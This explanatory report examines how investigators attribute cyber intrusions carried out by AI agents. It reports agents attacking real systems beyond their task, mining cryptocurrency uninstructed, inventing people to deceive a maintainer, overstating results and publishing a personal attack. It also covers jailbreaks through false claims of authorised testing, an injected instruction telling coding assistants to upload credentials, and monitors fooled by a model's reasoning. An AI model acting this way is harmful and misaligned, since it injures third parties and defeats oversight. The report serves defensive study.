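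Defenders can update their methods too. Pasquini and colleagues can add a model to their collection from a few sample runs without rebuilding the test. In a small public trial, they also used their decoys to identify a DeepSeek model and harness that were not in the original collection. But defenders can collect samples only from models they can run, which rules out unreleased models such as OpenAI's.

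Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect hostile agents to blend in with organisations' own agents. If the Rotterdam company already had an agent that updated its price list every night, evidence that an agent had opened the list would not point to an intruder unless investigators could show that the agent was not the company's own. An intruder may also divide the work among several models. The writing at one decoy might then identify a model that did only a small part of the job, and each provider would see only the requests sent to its own model.

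Many intrusions will not fit neatly into one category. An agent can write and run a script, so most of the recorded actions may come from ordinary software even though an agent planned them. People and agents can also share the work, as in a campaign against about 30 organisations that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. A test that labels the whole campaign "agent" is mostly right about who carried out the steps, but it misses the people who started it.

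Investigators can avoid some of this confusion by classifying each part of an intrusion separately. Marek might have logged in himself at 11 p.m., slowly typed a few commands and then left an agent to work until morning. The log might show when the pace of commands changed. But even if investigators proved that an agent sent every command after midnight, Marek might still have told it exactly what to take.

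## Can investigators tell whose agent it was and whether it was following orders?

Once investigators know that an agent sent the commands, they still have to find out who ran it and whether that party intended the theft. They may be able to answer only one of these questions. A provider's log might contain a clear instruction to steal the price list, sent from an account in a false name. Or Marek might admit that the agent was his but insist that he had asked only for published prices. Investigators have faced both situations in real cases.

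### Who ran the agents in GTG-1002?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days mapping the campaign against about 30 organisations. The intruders got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. Anthropic's shorter post with the same title mentions perhaps four to six important human decisions in each hacking campaign. The post originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

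People still controlled the campaign, because they chose the targets and approved each major step, including which data to take. They had also built the software that directed Claude, a task that Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the hardest part. There is therefore little doubt that the operators intended the intrusions, but their identity is disputed.

The full report states as fact that a Chinese state sponsored the group, while the shorter post says that Anthropic assesses this "with high confidence". Neither gives evidence for this. Klein gave some in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, and said there was more he could not disclose.

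| Klein's evidence | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | The same group or a related one | Shared suppliers, or mistakes in the earlier attributions |
| Targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security | A state customer | Another buyer who wanted the same information |
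| Mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and never at weekends | People with office jobs | Any employer with those hours |
| Apparently no activity on a Chinese holiday | People living in China | Coincidence, or a holiday that other countries share |

This group's agents had to wait for people to approve their work, so the operators' office hours still showed in the logs. Klein himself treated the hours and the holiday as minor, circumstantial details. The infrastructure overlap could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing what overlapped. Anthropic's disclosures support a reasonable case that the operators were office workers in China, and a weaker one that the Chinese state sponsored them. If Anthropic's high confidence is justified, it must rest largely on evidence the company has kept private.

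Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that Anthropic's report contained no indicators and nothing that defenders could act on. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint and added that the report gave no "attribution hint" either. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had failed.

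Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had signed information-sharing agreements. This is a fair answer to Beaumont's worry about defenders, at least for those with such an agreement. Intruders can also learn from published indicators which traces gave them away. But private sharing does not help readers check the claim about China, and even the firms that received the indicators may not have received the evidence for a sponsor.

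Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different objection. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, which the company was likely to be monitoring, when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. However, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, which Anthropic says kept them from being noticed for a while. People who wanted attention would have had less reason to do this. The operators may simply have thought Claude was the best tool available, or they may have been contractors without access to anything better.

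Anthropic published more evidence in its next major set of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes indicators for several groups. Anthropic says its attribution of one group is consistent with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for roughly the group Mandiant called APT29. Outsiders can compare the indicators with their own records, which they could not do for GTG-1002.

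The same report describes GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, but someone who uses the same AI account for coursework, job applications and hacking gives the provider evidence that no victim would have.

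Anthropic named a sponsor for GTG-1002 but no individuals. It identified individuals in GTG-10007 without naming a sponsor, although it calls the operation espionage and says some of the material collected matched state intelligence priorities. The group used its agents against targets around the world, but its members did hands-on work only on victims inside China, which would be unexpected for a foreign-intelligence unit. They might have been working for a state, hoping to be hired by one, or practising.

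Anthropic also warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Klein thought the GTG-1002 campaign would once have needed a team of about ten people.

### What the provider sees, and when it sees less

A model provider can see the account and its requests, and can often see when a person stepped in and whether the account was also targeting other victims. The victim knows better than the provider which commands worked and what the intruder took.

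The provider learns about those results mainly from what the agent sends back, which can be wrong. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. A provider that counted every reported success would count too many, so it also needs the victims' records.

The provider and the victim may also each see activity that looks innocent. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, points out in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that the provider in such a campaign sees what looks like someone testing their own network, while the victim sees what could be an engineer doing routine work. The pattern becomes clear only over a long sequence of actions, which a capable operator can divide among several providers. Irregular has an interest in the problem seeming serious because it sells simulations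 of such attacks, but an attack on Mexican government systems showed that the problem was real.

That attack began in December 2025. According to Claims Journal (2026), the operator stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The operator mainly used Claude, and switched to ChatGPT when Claude had trouble or lacked information. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered the intrusion because the operator had left long conversations with Claude where anyone on the internet could find them.

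Gambit could see how the intruder used both companies' tools from the intruder's own records. Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated the use of their own tools and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI said its tools had refused the intruder's requests, while Gambit said ChatGPT had supplied useful advice. These statements could both be true of different requests. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, which examines the part of the campaign aimed at a water utility, also found that Claude did most of the technical work.

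Investigators could tell fairly clearly from the conversations that the operator wanted as many government identities as possible, but not who the operator was. Gambit doubted that a foreign government was involved and named no group. In September 2026, Unit 42 was still using a provisional label, CL-CRI-1131, for what appears to be related activity in Mexico. Those intruders ran their own web interface for using several models, so a record of their requests sat on a server they controlled, which they left exposed. Unit 42 thinks such carelessness is still the most reliable way to track less skilled intruders, but investigators can't count on intruders being careless.

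The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems, and the national electoral institute said it had found no recent unauthorised access. Claude may have exaggerated in the conversations, or the victims may not have noticed the intrusions, which is common enough that their denials are not conclusive.

An intruder who uses a downloadable model may leave no record with a provider. VentureBeat describes malware from the Russian group Fancy Bear that used Qwen2.5-Coder, a downloadable Chinese model, to write commands as the malware ran. If an intruder reaches such a model through a hosting company, the host may have logs, but if the model runs on the intruder's own computer, investigators have to obtain that computer. Published cases probably overrepresent intruders who used commercial models and omit most of those who followed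 Saade's reasoning and used a private one, because the companies that run commercial models are the ones looking.

### What counts as evidence of intent?

Once investigators know whose agent it was, the most direct evidence of intent is the task the operator set. If Marek typed "find published freight prices", that would support his story, but "get me their confidential list" would contradict it. Investigators should give less weight to the reasons an operator offers with the task, because they are less trustworthy. The operators of GTG-1002 said they were doing defensive testing, and the Mexican intruder claimed to be looking for flaws in return for a reward.

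Warnings are useful evidence because they make it harder for the person warned to claim a misunderstanding. Claude told the Mexican intruder that a request to delete logs was a red flag and that honest testers document their work, but the intruder carried on. OpenAI's own alerts before the intrusion at Hugging Face suggest that the company could have prevented the intrusion, but they are not evidence that it wanted one.

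Switching off safeguards is similarly ambiguous. A criminal does it to get the model's help with a crime, and a company testing its own model does it to measure what the model can do. Switching them off is good evidence that the operator accepted some risk. To learn what the operator wanted, investigators need to know why the operator did it and what else the operator did to contain the agent.

Investigators can also ask who gained. Marek could sell a price list. OpenAI's gain from breaking into Hugging Face is much harder to see, since the agents were trying to do well on a test that was supposed to give OpenAI an accurate result. But an operator can profit from an accident, and a crime that fails may benefit nobody, so this evidence is most useful when combined with the agent's instructions.

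### Matching alerts to training logs

The developers of ROME, an AI model for agents, had the opposite problem from Gambit's. They knew whose computers were involved but had to work out whether anyone had ordered the activity on them. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the firewall at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing service, reported a burst of violations from the developers' training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated it as an ordinary security incident, caused by a configuration error or an outside intruder.

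The violations recurred at irregular times. The developers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They saw in the model's logs that the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic. None of the task prompts contained a request for mining or for the connection the agent opened to an outside machine, and the tasks required neither.

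The match in timing is stronger evidence the less often the agent was running code. Suppose there were ten alerts. If the agent ran code 10 percent of the time, ten unrelated alerts would all coincide with it by chance only once in 10 billion cases. If it ran code 90 percent of the time, they would all coincide about one time in three. The logs of the agent's own actions are more important than the timing because they connect the agent to the traffic directly.

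These logs make an outside intruder much less likely but do not rule one out. The developers built many of their training tasks from public code, and a stranger could have hidden instructions in it. Knowing who would have received the mined currency would help to test this, but the paper does not include this information. The paper is also the developers' own account, so the case is best treated as a probable example of uninstructed action. The case does show how easily an operator can mistake its own agent for an intruder.

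### When the agent's reasoning is the evidence

Two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the victims before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the search, the incidents would probably have gone undetected, and nobody would have tried to attribute them.

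While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found runs that its first scan had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. An operator that says it has checked its logs may therefore be wrong even if it is honest.

In each case, Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. It had also told the model that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a configuration error in an environment built by Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic had therefore ordered an attack but had not intended these victims. This makes the incidents less clear-cut than ROME's mining, which was unrelated to its tasks.

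In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had mostly attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The main evidence that the models believed this was that they had written it in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

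The change came mainly from the case of Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions.

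Anthropic also questioned the model at many points in the record, as if someone had interrupted the run. The model admitted possible real-world harm in 27 percent of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Its answers also changed with the wording of the question, so investigators should be wary of treating them as witness testimony.

A better method was to edit the record, restart the model from that point and see whether it behaved differently. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent with or without the added signs. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed it. Only an unmistakable statement that the system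 was real stopped the model from using its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic now attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the model was consciously lying, and attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence of a mismatch between that state and its statements. The replays can't reproduce the original environment exactly, and Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results. They show what the model tends to do in a situation, but don't establish why it acted as it did in the incident. Still, they start from the real record of the run, so they are more informative than giving an agent its original instruction again.

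Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often in replays that suggested nobody had authorised it. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most of the replays, so Anthropic thinks the stop may have been luck.

Anthropic also tested AI monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed this incident because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation. A human investigator who reads only the reasoning could make the same mistake. In an outside investigation, only the provider may be able to run these experiments, since it has both the model and the records. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks, which would let someone other than the operator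 check Anthropic's conclusions.

### Did the agents "go rogue"?

After OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, experts disagreed about how to describe what its agents had done. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in a story carried by The Korea Times that talk of an AI acting on its own took pressure off the company. He said the system had followed the instructions in its prompt, and "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called the attack "almost entirely self-directed" and was struck that the agents had apparently chosen Hugging Face themselves.

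Shea-Blymyer and Cools can both be right, because they are mostly talking about different levels of attribution. At the tactical level, nobody at OpenAI chose the steps of the intrusion. The agents also chose the victim, at the operational level, and the later reports support Shea-Blymyer on this. Cools is mainly concerned with the strategic level, or who was responsible. People at OpenAI decided to run the test, to use a model that was less likely to refuse, and to rely on barriers that did not hold.

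Shea-Blymyer concedes much of this when he compares the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the student in a room and leaving for the weekend. The student chooses to break out, but most people would also have questions for the teacher.

Cools went too far in saying that the system "followed specific instructions". OpenAI's prompt asked for complex attacks as part of the test, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If every act in pursuit of a task counted as following instructions, an agent could act uninstructed only by abandoning its task, and investigators could not distinguish OpenAI from a company that had ordered the theft.

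Anthropic's replays suggest a way to study how much the human decisions mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40 percent, and without a reminder it never stopped. The people who wrote the prompt could therefore have made a large difference by setting limits, but the limits soon became less effective because the model tended to continue what it was already doing. The figures come from one incident with another company's model, so we cannot infer from them how OpenAI's agents would have responded.

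Cools was right to ask whom a description benefits, but the answer varies. A company accused of carelessness may prefer to say that its agent acted alone, while a company that sells the agent may prefer to blame a configuration error, which is easier to fix than a reckless model. Anthropic leaned towards the configuration error in its July account, and its September account was less flattering to its product. The September account is somewhat more credible for that reason and because more evidence supports it.

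In the Rotterdam case, the provider's log might show that Marek typed "get me their prices, I don't care how". He would not have ordered a break-in, and he might truthfully say that he never expected one, but he would have told the agent that he would accept any method. Even if investigators established exactly what he typed and what the agent did next, reasonable people would still disagree about how responsible he was for the theft.

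## Could the evidence have been planted or the identity borrowed?

Everything the investigators know about Marek comes from records, which someone could have planted or created with his stolen passwords. Intruders used false flags and borrowed identities long before AI agents existed, so analysts have some experience detecting them.

### How analysts caught three earlier deceptions

During the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018, intruders wiped files with a program called Olympic Destroyer. Analysts at several companies noticed similarities to Chinese groups and to Lazarus, a North Korean group. The most striking similarity was in the "Rich header", where Microsoft's programming software automatically lists the tools used to build a program. The list in the file-wiping component was identical to the one in an earlier Lazarus program.

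On Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, analysts describe comparing the list with the rest of the component. According to the list, the component's authors had mainly used Visual Studio 6, which dates from the 1990s, but the code came from Visual Studio 2010. Someone must therefore have copied the list from Lazarus. The analysts also found another version of the component, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels near the Games, with a list that looked genuine. They think the component's authors were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake list.

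Kaspersky had spotted the match with Lazarus on 13 February but held back because it seemed too good to be true. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* was also cautious, because the program shared code with several unrelated groups, which could mean that someone was trying to confuse researchers. Exposing the fake removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the real intruder. American intelligence sources blamed Russian military spies in February, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018). The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites.

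In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages in support of Islamic State. CFR's *Compromise of TV5 Monde* says the claim initially misled French authorities. By June, a French judicial source was telling reporters that investigators were "leaning towards the lead of Russian hackers", according to The Moscow Times (2015). Sophos' *IRON TWILIGHT Supports Active Measures* puts it more firmly, saying that French police announced that month that the Russian group APT28 was responsible. (IRON TWILIGHT is another name for APT28.)

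The security company FireEye found that the Cyber Caliphate's website used the same block of addresses, server and registrar as APT28, according to Security Affairs' *FireEye claims Russian APT28 hacked France's TV5Monde Channel*. Investigators also reportedly found that someone had typed the code in Cyrillic during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for 'Cyber Caliphate' Attack on TV5Monde*. Packet Storm adds that the jihadist messages were full of grammatical mistakes, but that is weak evidence because real supporters of Islamic State make mistakes too. The shared server is much better evidence because the intruders had disguised what the public would see but not the infrastructure behind it.

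Turla, a group that probably works from Russia, used other hackers' tools and access. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described Turla's use of two tools, Neuron and Nautilus. NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), prepared with the US National Security Agency, reported that the tools were very likely Iranian. On some victims' computers, a tool was first installed from an IP address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla later connected to it from its own infrastructure.

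Turla searched more than 3,500 internet addresses for another of the Iranians' tools, which suggests the two groups were not working together, since a partner could have asked where the tools were. The NCSC concluded that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing. Turla had also broken into the Iranians' infrastructure and taken lists of victims, login details and recordings of what the Iranians typed. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* calls this the first publicly known case of one state's hackers hijacking a rival's infrastructure to reach more victims.

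An analyst who looked only at the tools might have blamed Iran, though the advisory does not claim that Turla wanted this. Turla also had the secret keys that the tools required, so a working key does not prove that its user is the rightful owner.

### Why a consistent forgery is expensive

Analysts uncovered each of these deceptions by comparing one kind of evidence with another. The header did not match the code, the propaganda did not match the servers, and the Iranian tools did not match the later connections. A forger has to make all the evidence agree, because a single contradiction may be enough to reveal the forgery.

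Suppose a forger leaves ten traces that investigators can check and has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, the forger will get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. A consistent set of fake traces is therefore much harder to produce than a single one, especially if it has to include several years of payments and server records.

We can't learn from these cases how often false flags succeed, because a perfect one would look like a correct attribution. But if analysts dismiss every clear match as too good to be true, a guilty group can leave its usual traces and claim it was framed. Kaspersky had stronger grounds than suspicion because it showed that the header could not belong to the file.

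### Do AI agents make imitation cheaper?

Joe Saunders of RunSafe expects AI to make false flags easier. He told IT Brew that it could help intruders imitate another group's style, language and choice of infrastructure. If AI raised the forger's chance of getting each trace right from 90 to 99 percent, all ten traces would hold up about 90 percent of the time. A careful AI agent might also have included the fake header that Olympic Destroyer's developers apparently forgot.

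There is some evidence that AI makes disguise easier. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* summarises a TrendAI report on a Russian-linked campaign against more than 20 organisations. When security systems detected the hackers' software, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. But the example only shows AI helping hackers hide their own habits, which is easier than convincingly adopting someone else's.

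Other clues were already easy to fake. An Odia-language ETV Bharat article (2026) about a Google report describes an exposed server whose settings for an automated attack system contained notes in Russian. A language model can write such notes in seconds, so they are weak evidence of where the operator lives. The same server held data stolen from French websites, which is far better evidence of what the operator had been doing.

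The best reply to Saunders is that a forger cannot easily reach some of the evidence. A model provider keeps its logs on its own computers, and a bank keeps its own payment records. UglyGorilla's question about "cyber troops" had been on a forum since 2004. An AI model could write ten years of forum posts in an afternoon, but it could not make someone else's server show that they had been there since then.

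Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42 thinks AI makes attribution slightly harder and may require different methods. Tim Chang of the security company Thales points out that AI also helps defenders examine traffic. Both work for companies that sell security products, but their view fits the earlier cases. As imitation gets easier, investigators should give less weight to what a trace looks like and more to who kept the record. They still have to consider account theft, because an intruder who can't forge a provider's log may be able to use someone else's account.

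### A person who claims to be an agent

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking open-source projects, including some owned by Microsoft and the software company Datadog. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (*hackerbot-claw*, 2026) accepted this description and called the attacker an autonomous bot. The security advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) also called the campaign autonomous.

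Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, examined the account's activity more closely and concluded that a person was using a language model to carry out the attacks, and that the agent persona was "partly functional, partly cover story". Some steps were too quick for a person, with only 11 seconds between copying a project and uploading a change. But 10 of the 69 automated jobs on the profile had a manual trigger, and these fell into four working sessions at similar times of day. The attacker also reduced the account's visible activity soon after stealing an important credential.

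Cohen's conclusion is plausible, but these signs do not prove it. A program can send the same command that a person sends by clicking a button, and an agent might also choose to be discreet. In the summary, Cohen even calls it highly likely that the agent operated autonomously, apparently meaning that nobody directed the individual steps. A person could still have chosen the targets.

These reports establish that one account attacked several projects and that much of its work was automated, but none of them identifies the operator. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) says only that the account claimed to run on Opus 4.5, but still concludes that the campaign shows what autonomous agents can do. Nobody has published provider logs that would confirm the model.

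People could pose as agents even more easily on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Li notes that anyone with the right key could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, found that several famous screenshots of "AI" posts either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Ian Ahl of Permiso Security explains in an iAfrica article that the site also left its agents' credentials exposed for a time, so a person could take one and post as somebody else's agent.

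Ordinary software can also use an agent's name. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week from software that used the name of a popular consumer agent while testing stolen passwords. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed, whereas a real shopping agent would sometimes have looked at a product. Across five industries that week, the security company Cequence counted about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent visits.

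### An outsider who borrows an account or an agent

Criminals also use other people's access to AI models. According to ETV Bharat, Mandiant dealt with many cases in 2026 in which intruders took over a cloud account and used the owner's AI computing allowance. In such a case, investigators could trace the activity to an innocent customer even if the provider's log were completely accurate.

The hackerbot-claw campaign left two innocent names in the records. GitHub showed that a project's own bot account had uploaded one of the attacker's changes. Sharma suspected a stolen credential, and the project's owner, Aqua Security, later confirmed the theft. Another malicious change carried a real contributor's email address. Cohen thinks the attacker's software most likely picked up the address from the computer it was running on. If so, the evidence pointed to an innocent person even though nobody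 had tried to frame them.

The attacker also published a tampered programming tool with instructions for AI assistants on other people's computers. One version told the assistant to collect login details and upload them through the programmer's own GitHub account. Investigators would then have found a genuine agent, a genuine account and the programmer's computer, all of which would suggest the programmer was responsible. Cohen found no public sign that such an upload had happened.

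In the Rotterdam case, investigators could compare activity on Marek's account on the night of the theft with his usual use. A new login location or a sudden rise in his bill would support his claim that someone had stolen his password. A careful thief could avoid some of these differences, but would have to learn Marek's habits first. Marek could fake a few of them himself, so investigators would also want other evidence that his password was stolen.

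### An agent that invents people

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, disclosed that an agent had posed as several people. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with various models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented people to help get it approved.

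Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer about the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the account that had proposed the change then argued with him, and a second account claimed to have reviewed the code and found it useful. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change.

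Demir could answer the tactical question without knowing who had written the code. But the two accounts seemed to belong to independent witnesses, when the same agent was using both. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so investigators could not assume that only one agent had used each account.

AISI's security staff discovered the incident when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and they then read the agent's records. An outside investigator who had only the public discussion would probably have looked for a human criminal. The choice of victim would not have helped the investigator, because the agent had mistakenly connected the developer's email domain with the exercise, and no real quarrel or plan linked the developer to AISI.

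According to AISI, nobody told the agent to deceive people or told it not to. AISI had deliberately given it open internet access and switched off some safeguards, and these choices helped make the deception possible. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions affected real people.

Agents can also pass for people without using a made-up identity. Help Net Security describes an agent that used a telephone company's website while posing as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of the browser came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. The share of the agent's traffic using the new version rose from almost none to about 98 percent in 48 hours, which suggested that one operator was updating all the browsers together. No single visit would have revealed this. The security company Cequence judged the activity automated but harmless, so a disguise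 isn't necessarily evidence of bad intent.

### An operator who blames the agent

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, after he rejected its code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The maintainer gives his own odds in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog.

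| Explanation | His odds | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | Long, rapid activity and AI-like writing | The operator could have sent an order |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout and waited six days to come forward | No order has come to light |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | People had posed as agents elsewhere | The activity was too fast and continuous |

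According to The Shamblog, the agent was active for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that an agent was running, but not that it attacked without being told to. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something such an agent might do on its own, but noted that an operator could easily request it while keeping full control.

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down." It matched a file the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could have controlled both posts, so the match is not independent confirmation. The operator's statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", probably because a "not" is missing, but investigators should not have to guess the intended wording of a suspect's denial.

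Provider logs could settle much of this. But the operator had used models from several providers so that no single company had the full picture, and investigators would need to combine the providers' logs. The maintainer had none of these logs. His 75 percent is a reasonable personal estimate, but it deserves low confidence.

### Why an agent's own record is not enough

Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of them. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's record with records that the agent could not change.

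Investigators of Marek's agent might have logs from the Warsaw server, the model provider and the freight company's database. The agent may have been able to edit the server log. The provider's log is safer, but it would include any false result that the harness sent. The freight company's log is more independent, unless the agent also gained control of that system. Marek could also have given his agent an innocent task through one account and ordered the theft through another, so a log from one provider that shows only the innocent task does not clear him.

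Even a small chance of forgery can greatly weaken evidence. In the earlier example, complete records were 10,000 times as probable if the agent had acted uninstructed, and finding them raised the probability that it had from one in 1,000 to about 91 percent. Suppose such records always exist when an agent acts uninstructed, but there is also a 1 percent chance of finding convincing forgeries when it does not. The records are then only about 99 times as probable if the agent acted uninstructed, and the final probability is about 9 percent. Independent corroboration can help by reducing that 1 percent chance.

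### What a signed identifier would prove

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents carry signed identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure, such as power networks. An agent's software would sign its requests with a secret key. The recipient could check the signature with a matching public key but could not use that key to create new signatures. If a trusted register listed each agent's operator, investigators would know whom to ask about a signed request.

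| Question about the Rotterdam theft | What a valid signature would show |
|---|---|
| Did the request use the key registered to Marek's agent? | Yes |
| Did Marek's agent send it? | Only if nobody else could use the key |
| Which model and harness were running? | Not without a separate check of the software |
| Did Marek order the theft? | Nothing |

Signed identifiers would have exposed the password thieves at the marketplace, who had copied only an agent's name. The identifiers would not have exposed the agent that presented itself as a browser at the telephone company, or the people AISI's agent invented. A missing signature does not show that a visitor is human, because an agent can choose not to sign.

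Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that identity systems can also help reveal what an agent intends, but a signature alone can't do this, since Marek's agent could have signed every request it made during the theft. They also recommend research into runtime attestation, technical proof of what software is running. Attestation could help confirm the model and harness, but an approved agent can still receive a criminal task.

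An impersonator would have to steal a key or take control of the agent rather than just copy a name, and the theft might leave traces. But a stolen key could make an innocent operator look guiltier than a copied name would. Operators would need a quick way to cancel a stolen key, and investigators would need to know who had access to it when the request was signed.

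## How sure must a government be before it names someone or acts?

Suppose the Dutch police conclude that Marek very probably ordered his agent to steal the price list. They could announce it, warn him privately, or say nothing and watch his dealings with the data broker, which might lead them to the rival freight company. Being fairly sure that he did it is not enough for them to decide among these options.

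Governments can accuse a foreign intruder publicly, raise the matter with it privately, or keep the knowledge to themselves and their partners. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat certainty about the culprit as one of many considerations. They argue that a government should first know what it wants from an accusation, such as establishing a rule of behaviour, deterring the next intrusion, forcing the intruder to rebuild its tools, getting defenders to fix a weakness quickly, or showing that its own agencies deserve their budgets. It should then consider what the accusation would reveal about its intelligence, how serious the incident was, its relations with the accused state, and what it could do next.

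A government can be sure who is responsible long before it says so publicly. In April 2018, for example, Dutch officers caught four Russian military-intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch government could hardly have been surer who they were, but it waited almost six months to tell the public, which gave it time to coordinate with allies. It then released copies of the men's passports and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to the airport in Moscow. Egloff and Smeets think this would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by breaking into Russian computers, because publishing the evidence would have ended that access.

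Accusations may also achieve less than governments hope. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of disclosures about nine hacking groups. Publicity interrupted the groups' work for a while but did not deter them from similar operations later.

An agent that acted without being told to has no reputation to lose, so nobody can shame it. Naming its operator could still make other operators more careful, and naming the model and harness could help other companies check their own systems.

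### What governments publish

Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 official statements that linked a cyber operation to another state. They wrote the study for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank. The United States made 109 of the statements, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan six. Every statement described the operation and specified an actor, but only some mentioned evidence, and few gave a likelihood or confidence level.

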